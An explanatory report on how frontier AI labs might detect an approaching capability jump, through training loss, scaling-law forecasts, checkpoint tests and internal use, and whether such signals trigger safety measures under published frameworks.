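# Signs inside AI labs that a capability jump is near, and whether they set off safety measures

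## What is a capability jump, and who sees it first?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spend months developing each one before the public can use it. During that time, their staff gather evidence about how strong the model will be, including measurements such as the error rate of a half-trained model and researchers' impressions that the new model can do things the last one could not. This evidence usually points to ordinary progress, but occasionally it points to a capability jump, a rise in what a developer's best model can do that is clearly larger or faster than the recent trend.

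A leading indicator is a measurement or observation that changes how likely a jump seems before anyone has confirmed it. Developers have many of these indicators and outsiders have few, so for weeks or months a company may be the only one that knows something new is coming. It can use that time to test the model for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft, warn a government or get to market first.

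### Which trend, and on which test?

A rise in capability counts as a jump only when compared with a trend. The research group Epoch AI tracks this trend with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

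OpenAI's step from GPT-4o to its reasoning model o1 was steep. GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's in-house index, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). (Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7, so the two scales are close.) The models came out seven months apart, but at 6 points a year the 15.5-point gap would have taken about two and a half years to cover.

The jump does not show up in pretraining loss, which is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text it has not seen. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but also a lower score, 137 to o3's 149.

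People argue over the word "jump" because the same improvement can look abrupt on one test and gradual on another. Sometimes the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about one attempt in 200. At 95% it finishes one in 13, and at 99% three in five. A test that scores only finished tasks would therefore show near-total failure turning into regular success, even though accuracy on single steps rose by only nine percentage points.

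Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), looked for a break in the trend on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to past results and checked how well each one predicted models that came out later. On three measures, a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted later models better than a single straight line. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suspects that developers have not aimed their recent training at that kind of task. It also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, which is too little to detect a break with any confidence.

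Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale. One of the three accelerating measures is the time horizon devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon so that steady doubling would count as steady progress. If the same figures were plotted in hours, steady doubling would look like acceleration.

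Whether a model counts as a jump also depends on whose trend it is compared with. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, guesses that the computing power behind the model was roughly in line with the industry trend. That may still have been a lot for Anthropic, in which case the jump could be a one-off that fades as the company's spending returns to normal. The post also raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models to its in-house tests, which would make the jump look bigger than it was. For safety purposes, a developer's own trend is the more useful baseline because the developer's tests and safeguards have had to keep up with it, but it is also harder for outsiders to reconstruct.

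### From trial run to release

A full training run for a frontier model (one at or near the best in the world) costs too much to risk on an untested idea, so researchers first try the idea on small models and extrapolate. The earliest sign of a jump is a method that gets the same result from much less computing. Developers call this a compute multiplier, and they call the size of a run, adjusted for such gains, its effective compute. The few researchers who ran the experiment know first, followed by whoever decides which ideas go into the full run.

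Safety staff may also hear of it at this point. Research teams and the teams that test for dangerous abilities often work together to identify planned runs that may produce a jump, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association. They ask whether the model will be a major launch in the company's top product line, what kinds of input it will handle, how much computing power it will need and which multipliers it includes.

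The model then goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict each next word or word fragment in an enormous amount of text, while the engineers running it watch the loss fall. Jared Kaplan, who works with such loss curves as Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). If the loss drops below what the trial runs predicted, the pretraining team knows before anyone has asked the model a question.

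Engineers periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, which colleagues can test. The signal at this stage is a score far outside the pattern of earlier models. The Frontier Model Forum describes quick automated comparisons for this purpose. By April 2025 some developers had begun to build dashboards that show the scores live, but this was not yet established practice. An evaluation team can see the signal if the development team shares the checkpoints. A model fresh from pretraining is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions, so a low score may mean little.

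In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model attempts problems in programming, science and other fields, and the training strengthens whatever earned a good grade. The share of hard problems it solves is the sign to watch. The people who run this training see it first, and in a large company they may not be the people who watched the loss during pretraining. The near-equal losses suggest that most of o1's advantage over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning, so a company whose alarms covered only pretraining would have missed it.

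Then employees start to use the model. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often before any public release. It can extend access from a few teams to much of the company. Engineers then see the jump in their own work, as they find that they can hand over tasks they used to do themselves.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) collects what is publicly known about how long this stage lasts. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for roughly six months. For GPT-5, the public record shows three weeks of testing by contractors, though OpenAI's own use may well have started earlier. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview available internally on February 24, 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on April 7. The stage could grow longer again. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company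 may hesitate to release a model that speeds up AI research, because its competitors would benefit too.

Customers, rival developers and independent testers can try a model once it is released, but they still do not see everything. Mythos Preview went to a small set of cybersecurity partners, so most people could judge it only from what Anthropic wrote about it. Some signals also stay inside the lab long after release. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's successive models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. When OpenAI published the numbers in November, customers were already using models from the period of faster decline.

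### What a company does with the news

A lab can make two quite different decisions in response to the same signal. It can move money, computing and people towards the new capability, and it can also start a safety process, which means more evaluation, tighter security or disclosure outside the company.

Investment is easier to start than a safety process. A research director can back a promising method on a hunch, because a wrong guess wastes some computing time and a right one may put the company ahead. A safety process can delay a launch or give away secrets, and much of its benefit goes to people outside the company. Investment also often comes first. Developers pick out the runs that may produce a jump by asking about a model's place in the product line and its planned computing budget, both of which management has already decided to pay for. So the safety team learns that a jump is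 likely partly from the company's spending decisions.

The developer largely decides what happens next. According to the Frontier Model Forum's guide, a large jump in a risky area "may warrant immediate investigation and more thorough testing". If the tests confirm the worry, developers "may" tighten security for the rest of the training run or limit who can use the model. An informal signal is a sign of this kind, which people in a lab act on even though no written rule requires them to. A formal trigger is a condition in a policy or law that, when met, obliges a developer to take a stated step.

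Many existing formal triggers are in frontier safety frameworks. These are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when those capabilities appear. Most contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a published policy and nine whose policies include thresholds.

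A threshold is defined by what a model can do, so a developer normally needs test results from a fairly capable version of the model to know that it has reached one. A surprising trial run, or a loss curve below the forecast, can come months earlier, but the company doesn't have to act on such signs unless its policy mentions them. Early-warning evaluations, which are designed to raise an alarm before a model reaches a threshold, cover part of that gap.

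An early sign leads to protection only if five things happen in turn. The sign has to appear, somebody has to recognise what it means, somebody with authority has to decide on a response, and the company has to carry it out. People outside the company then have to hear about it, or they can neither check the response nor prepare for the model themselves.

A capability jump is hard to recognize, even when falling loss suggests one is coming, because a lab may not know what to test for. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects "further transformative capabilities" as the company's loss continues to fall. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in which Pachocki admits to not knowing what they will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today".

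Anthropic had a different difficulty in the summer of 2026, when it had plenty of measurements but could not be sure what they showed. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version that METR read had a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. Readers of the public version therefore got a more settled picture than the company had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

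### Who supplies the evidence

Most of what outsiders know about these signals comes from the companies themselves. Kaplan concedes that "labs rarely share this kind of data". Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, explains that OpenAI hesitated to publish its loss figures because they give competitors a clearer view of where it stands. Both companies published their curves within two weeks of each other, during a debate about shared limits on AI development, and they chose both the timing and the measure. That is no reason to think the numbers are wrong, but a company with an unflattering curve could have kept it private.

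Outside reviewers also depend on information from the labs. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey. The public saw only summaries of the results.

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed performance data on unreleased models and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. This is the best outside look at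 a frontier developer so far, but readers can do little to narrow the range because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic did so on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

Public records show when a lab announced a model and sometimes when internal use began, but rarely when someone first noticed that the model was unusual. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its internal debut, so it had known the model was unusual for at least that long.

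## Can a lab see a jump coming in its training loss?

Loss is the first measurement a developer has of a new model, and a lab can forecast it before paying for the full training run. But it gives advance notice of a capability jump only if a fall in loss comes with greater abilities in the finished model. Outsiders had little recent data on that link until November 2026, when OpenAI published its figures.

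### What the number measures

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score it, engineers look up the probability it gave to the token that really did come next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results over the whole text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model sees the first three words, and its score depends on the probability it gave to "chocolate". For a text of $N$ tokens the formula is

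$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $p$ is the probability the model gave it after reading everything before. This average is the cross-entropy loss. OpenAI calls it log-perplexity, because perplexity is its exponential:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

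Loss also measures compression. If a model predicts a text well, a program can use it to store the text in fewer bits, ideally $L/\ln 2$ bits per token. Pachocki treats prediction and compression as the same thing and argues that most other techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor. The argument is easiest to see with code, where a model has to work out what a function does to predict the expected output in a software test. Better prediction there requires something like understanding the program.

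### Forecasting a model before it exists

Loss is useful for planning because it falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. Researchers call this curve a scaling law and usually write it as

$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used in training, and $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is never fully predictable (nobody can be sure what name a programmer will pick for a variable, for example). The constant $a$ sets the size of the avoidable loss, and $b$ sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Researchers train a series of small models with the same recipe, measure the final loss of each, and fit the three constants. They then use the curve to predict the loss at the compute they plan to use for the big run.

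Returns diminish steeply: if $b$ is 0.1, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss, and the next tenfold increase removes a fifth of what remains. A better training method lowers the whole curve. If its compute multiplier is $m$, a run with compute $C$ reaches the loss that would have taken $mC$ with the old method, and the lab can see this straight away in small runs. So a lab can expect an unusually low loss either because it is about to use far more compute than before or because its trial runs came in below the old curve. A full run that beats even the updated forecast is a surprise, although engineers would first want to rule out a mistake, such as test text leaking into the training data.

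The best-known demonstration is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss. According to the 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI fitted such a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, measuring loss on text from its own codebase that the models had not trained on. It made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss landed very close to it. OpenAI then kept the finished model in-house for roughly six months, so it had a good estimate of the loss well over half a year before the public had the model.

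OpenAI also forecast a coding score, which was harder. The test was HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Small models almost never solve the difficult ones, so their ordinary scores sit near zero and leave nothing to extrapolate. OpenAI got round this by averaging the logarithm of the pass rate, which separates a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts from one that succeeds once in 10,000. It then fitted

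$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\ln(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

to models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast was good for most of the problems OpenAI tried it on, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. OpenAI had also dropped the hardest problems from the exercise. Even in this favourable case, then, predicting a skill took larger trial models than predicting the loss, and it worked for only part of one test.

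### OpenAI's figures

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 base models (models as they come out of pretraining). The chart runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI's newest flagship) and an unreleased internal model. Pachocki wants developers to use figures like these in shared limits on AI development. They are also the most detailed record of this signal that any frontier lab has given. The table converts the main values to perplexity and to the geometric mean probability that a model gives to the correct token.

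| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | above 45% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range OpenAI expects to be transformative | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

These look like small steps for such a large change in what the models can do, partly because most tokens in a program are easy to predict, such as closing brackets or a name that appeared one line earlier. Suppose only 2% of tokens are hard, and a new model raises the probability it gives to the right answer on those from 1% to 50%. Its overall loss would fall by 0.078, about the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But the loss would fall by about the same amount if the model improved slightly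 on every token, say from 50% to 54%, so someone who sees only the average can't tell which happened.

The decline was also very uneven. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, within about a year, and then OpenAI's base models almost stopped getting better at prediction. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was little different from GPT-4 almost three years earlier, and that the main exception in between was GPT-4.5, a larger model. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and has fallen a long way since.

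Raschka takes the figures as support for the view that pretraining has not hit a plateau, and would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. That would be far more informative, because the scaling law relates loss to compute, not time. OpenAI knows whether it found better methods or simply used much more compute, but readers can't tell from a chart with only dates.

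### The break in early 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the figures, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss falls by 0.022 a year on the first line and by 0.156 a year on the second, which starts in February 2026. Their "seven times faster" is the ratio of these two rates. The multiple is fairly uncertain. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR gives a range of roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The second line also covers less than a year of models.

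The two rates give very different amounts of warning. Take the fall from 0.76, the loss of the model that began solving open mathematics problems, to 0.69, the middle of the range that OpenAI expects to be transformative:

$$\frac{0.76-0.69}{0.022} \approx 3.2\ \text{years} \qquad\qquad \frac{0.76-0.69}{0.156} \approx 0.45\ \text{years}$$

The fall takes more than three years at the old rate and about five and a half months at the new one. Using the ends of OpenAI's range, 0.70 and 0.68, the new rate gives between four and a half and just over six months. Both estimates start from the date of the model with a loss of 0.76, so some of that time may already have passed.

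This is a crude extrapolation. The scaling law doesn't imply that loss falls in a straight line over time, and each equal step down takes more effective compute than the last. How much more depends on the irreducible loss. Suppose again that $b$ is 0.1. If the irreducible loss on this code is 0.3, going from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about five times as much effective compute. If it is 0.6, it takes about 300 times as much. Readers of the chart can't estimate the irreducible loss, so for all they can tell, the same published point could be a few months from the next milestone or a very long way off. OpenAI is in a much better position to know, because it can estimate the irreducible loss from its small runs.

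The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the break in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and the line bends at that point. On this account, OpenAI then worked through a backlog of ideas and unused computing capacity in a few large runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

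If gw is right, neither of METR's two rates is a good guide to the future, because the slow one includes a long stall and the fast one includes the catching up. A single line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 in 2026 falls by about 0.04 a year, and at that pace the next drop of 0.07 would take a little over a year and a half. That seems a more sensible central guess than five months for anyone without access to OpenAI's plans, though a company that uses AI to speed up its own research might well get there sooner.

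Anthropic's figures only partly fit the catch-up explanation. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on December 4. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks some of the difference may come from the years before, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. So a stall at OpenAI is probably part of why its curve broke so sharply, and something else may have helped both companies. The two curves use different test data, so their levels can't be compared.

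### A break in loss without a break in test scores

Techkoll reports that METR found no change in test scores to match the faster fall in loss in 2026, either in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in METR's own combined index. So far, a faster fall in loss doesn't appear to mean a faster rise in ability.

The opposite happened in 2024, when reasoning models steepened the Epoch trend while the loss of OpenAI's base models hardly moved. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, adds that this was an acceleration at one company. OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, and Anthropic's had a similar break only in late 2025. OpenAI has therefore had one clear break in test scores and one in loss, and neither has come with a break in the other measure. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that loss is not a good leading indicator.

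Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation on December 5. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time. A model writes thousands of tokens to answer a hard question, and models differ in how much that writing helps them. If a model gets better at using a long chain of reasoning, its test scores will rise even if its base model stays the same. According to Techkoll, the researchers think that OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between base model quality and the use of reasoning. Both indexes let models use output tokens freely, so they reflect both kinds of progress.

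On that account, OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from better use of long reasoning, and its gains in 2026 came more from better base models, while the combined score rose fairly steadily throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its research reports. It is plausible, and if it is right, a lab can't treat a sharp fall in loss as a sign of a jump without also knowing whether reasoning is still improving as fast as before. An index that averages many tests can also stay on trend while a model improves sharply in one field, and most of those tests don't measure the ability to solve open problems in mathematics.

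### GPT-4.5 as a test case

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the best case for testing training loss as a signal, because its loss was far below that of other models of the time. It scored higher than GPT-4o, an earlier model, and neither had reasoning training, so among models of that type the lower loss did correspond to a better model.

GPT-4.5 would have ranked first among OpenAI's models by loss, but it was the wrong type of model for hard problems. Customers who wanted those solved were better off with the reasoning model o1, which had come out shortly before. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, although GPT-5.5 came out at least a year later and is much stronger.

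In Raschka's account, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it use it. A low loss would then be a sign of potential. In early 2025 OpenAI already had a base model about as good as the one behind GPT-5.5, but needed about another year of progress in the later stages to turn it into a model as capable as GPT-5.5. That information would be useful to a safety team because it would show that a stronger model was possible without another breakthrough in pretraining, but it would not show when that model would arrive.

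Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much models can improve while loss stays the same. The study predicted the Epoch index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each one's base-model loss and release date. Together these explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a given loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace (52%, interval 35% to 75%) did not depend on lower loss.

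This is the strongest evidence available on the question. Loss clearly carries a lot of information about ability once one allows for the date, but a lab that watched only loss would miss about half of the progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which suggests that the share missed could be larger for those models for years at a time.

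### Can the figures themselves mislead?

OpenAI measured all 13 models on one fixed set of code from its own codebase. Private code is useful for this because it is unlikely to appear in text collected from the web. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the set is small, and nobody outside the company can run the same measurement on another developer's model.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement. One concern is the choice to measure loss on code. Developers have put more and more code into training, so newer models might improve on code much faster than on anything else. Ivanov's results are reassuring, because the type of text made little difference when loss was measured separately on web text, code and a mixed collection, all written after the models' training data ended. But those were open-weight models, and a single company's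 codebase is a narrower sample than Ivanov's three code datasets.

OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz raises the possibility that the chart does not correct for this. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 20. If one splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 22 longer ones, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.91. That gap is as large as some of the differences people are trying to interpret. Ivanov adjusted for the change in tokens. If OpenAI did not, the change may have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the long flat stretch look flatter than it was. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

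Loss can also make a model look much worse than it is. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, even though it could be arbitrarily capable. A lab is unlikely to build such a model by accident, but the example shows that the link between loss and ability holds for models trained in the usual way and could weaken if a developer had a reason to break it.

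These problems matter little to a lab that compares its own runs, using the same tokens and test text, and knows how much compute went into each. The harder problem for that lab is predicting what a model will be able to do at a given loss. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said of OpenAI's chart that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. OpenAI could label the model at 0.76 as the one that began solving open mathematics problems only after it had started solving them. Its range of 0.68 to 0.70 for transformative abilities is the kind of forecast that nobody managed to make for the earlier levels. A lab that expects its next model to reach 0.69 has good reason to schedule more testing than usual, but it can't use that number to choose between tests for biology, hacking or AI research.

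## How well do early tests predict what a model will be able to do?

Training loss can't show which skills a coming model will have, so a developer has to test for them directly on models it already has. These may be small trial models, checkpoints of the new model or models from the previous generation, all weaker than the finished model will be.

Extrapolating from early tests often fails. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published attempts to predict task scores from the loss of smaller models. The expected straight-line relationship fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss does track ability as long as the pretraining data stay the same. A lab that improves its data between the trial runs and the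 full run doesn't meet that condition.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The hardest abilities to forecast are those that small models lack entirely. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for skills, such as multi-step reasoning, that smaller models lack and that appear abruptly above a certain size. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the abruptness might come from how the skills are scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes their evidence that scores jump on all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy but improve steadily on smoother ones, such as the probability a model gives to the correct token.

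Consider a task with ten steps, all of which have to go right. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability

$$P = p^{10}$$

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% |

If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 95% raises success on the whole task from 11% to 60%. A lab that scored each step would have seen steady progress, but it couldn't have forecast the final score very precisely, because small errors in the per-step estimate compound. If it predicted 95% per step, give or take 3 percentage points, its forecast for the whole task would range from 43% to 82%. Real tasks are also messier, since a model may notice a mistake and repair it, or one mistake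 may cause several more.

Single-step tasks can produce the same effect if they have a pass mark. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the reported score as the probability that an underlying score $Z_s$, for a model of size $s$, exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$A_s = \mathbb{P}\{Z_s > \tau\}$$

If $Z_s$ rises gradually but most attempts land close together, nearly all of them cross the threshold at about the same time.

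Scoring methods don't explain every sudden jump in ability. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which sharp jumps remained even with continuous measures. These studies suggest that a model performs at chance until its loss falls below a critical value. The review also describes an analysis of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer went through an abrupt change in how well it used earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. This happened early in training, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. *Small-Scale Experiments* likewise concludes that better measures remove only some of the irregularity.

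If Schaeffer is right, jumps are easier to forecast but no less dangerous. Someone who uses a model to attack a network needs the whole attack to work, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A lab can use the smoother score as a sign that the all-or-nothing score is about to rise.

### Extending a curve

If weaker models already have some success at a task, a forecaster can fit a curve to their scores and extend it. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of doing this. Two of them fit an S-shaped curve directly from training compute or release date to the benchmark score. The other four go through a measure of general ability:

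1. Take the models that were the best of their time, and fit a straight line from release date (or compute) to general ability.
2. Fit an S-curve from general ability to the score on the target test, using all the available models.
3. Extend the line to a future date or a planned amount of compute, and put the resulting ability into the S-curve.

The study tested six ways to predict a model's benchmark scores, using 38 models and six benchmarks. It always fitted the methods on older models and predicted newer ones. For general ability, it used either a rating based on people's votes between chatbot answers or the single weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. The typical error ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points. The best method used release date to predict the combined benchmark score, then used that score to predict the result on the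 target test.

The team also forecast that by January 2026 the best systems would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast was a little high but about as accurate as expected from the method's record. A forecast based on dates assumes that progress will continue at its usual pace, so it can't predict a jump, but it gives a lab a baseline to measure one against.

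A lab can do better by testing a checkpoint on many benchmarks and using the result as its measure of general ability. The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index makes this fairly simple. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with the formula

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

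where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Once a lab has an estimate of $C_m$, it can read off an expected score on any benchmark in the collection.

A single general score can't show that a model is much better at some tasks than others. Ho and colleagues found that the formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified and overestimated several Claude models' scores on a test that uses images. If a developer trained a model heavily on hacking, its general score would probably understate its hacking ability.

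*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far in training and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for conventional S-curves. These errors are small, but a safety team cares about a handful of dangerous skills, and an average over 66 tasks could hide a large error on one of them.

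### Getting a signal from a model that fails

Curve-fitting fails when every available model scores near zero, because almost any S-curve fits those scores. For example, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, fitted a standard curve to the scores of the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The curve predicted that the largest model would score nearly 100% on a competition mathematics test, but it scored 12%.

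Their solution is to make the test easier by a known amount. They show each model part of a worked solution, from none of it to all of it in steps of a tenth, and record how accuracy rises. Then they fit one surface to the results of all the small models. Leaving out its adjustable floor and ceiling, it is

$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

where $C$ is the logarithm of the model's compute or size and $H$ is the amount of help. More help has much the same effect as a larger model, so the small models' scores with hints contain information about larger models without them. To make the forecast, they enter the large model's $C$ and set $H$ to zero.

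The median forecast error was 4.3 percentage points across five model families and three tests of mathematics and expert knowledge, compared with 21 for the standard method. In the most ambitious trial, a forecast based on models with at most a thousandth of the target model's compute came within 3 points of its actual score of 25.9%. That trial used a stronger "teacher" model to steer the small ones and relied on several training runs for most model sizes. When forecasts of this kind used only the original runs, usually one per size, their average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

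This is the most promising of the recent results, but it is still some way from being a safety tool. The 25.9% figure comes from school-level word problems, which leading models mastered long ago. The method also needs verified solutions to show the model, which will be hard to write for problems that nobody has solved. For longer tasks, the Stanford team suggests replaying part of a successful attempt as the hint and letting the model finish it, but they have not tried this on dangerous abilities.

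Fine-tuning can also expose an ability early. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) gives weak models extra training on a task, with varying amounts of data. With more data, weaker models can show the skill. The study fits a curve to this shift and extends it back to almost no extra data, to estimate when models will manage the task without the extra training, given only a few examples in the prompt. In some cases, the method correctly predicted whether a model with up to four times the compute would have the ability. That might cover a modest upgrade, but a new generation can easily use more compute than that.

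A lab can also let a model try a task many times and count rare successes, as OpenAI did to forecast GPT-4's coding score, or give partial credit for completing some of the steps. It can then extrapolate from those scores. Partial credit costs little once someone has divided the task into sensible steps, but repeated attempts can be very expensive. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a lab needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model, so 3,000 attempts would cost $9 million to $15 million.

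### Precursors and leading indicators

Some dangerous abilities are too complex or risky to test in full on every early model. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), from the safety lab Apollo Research, proposes testing for the smaller skills these abilities depend on. Apollo calls them "but for" skills because the dangerous action would be impossible without them. For example, a model that loses track of its goal after 20 steps can't run a long cyberattack alone. Apollo also proposes placing these skills on a scale from basic abilities to unacceptable risk, and having developers tell government AI institutes as soon as they find one of the skills in a model.

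Testing for a necessary skill works better for ruling a danger out than for predicting it. A model that lacks a skill required for an attack can't carry it out, but a model that has the skill may still lack several others, and the lab doesn't know how soon it will gain them. Experts can also choose the wrong skill to test. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that is bad at thinking up new biological threats but could still help with other parts of the work. Its guide adds that an attacker might combine two models, each of which fails alone.

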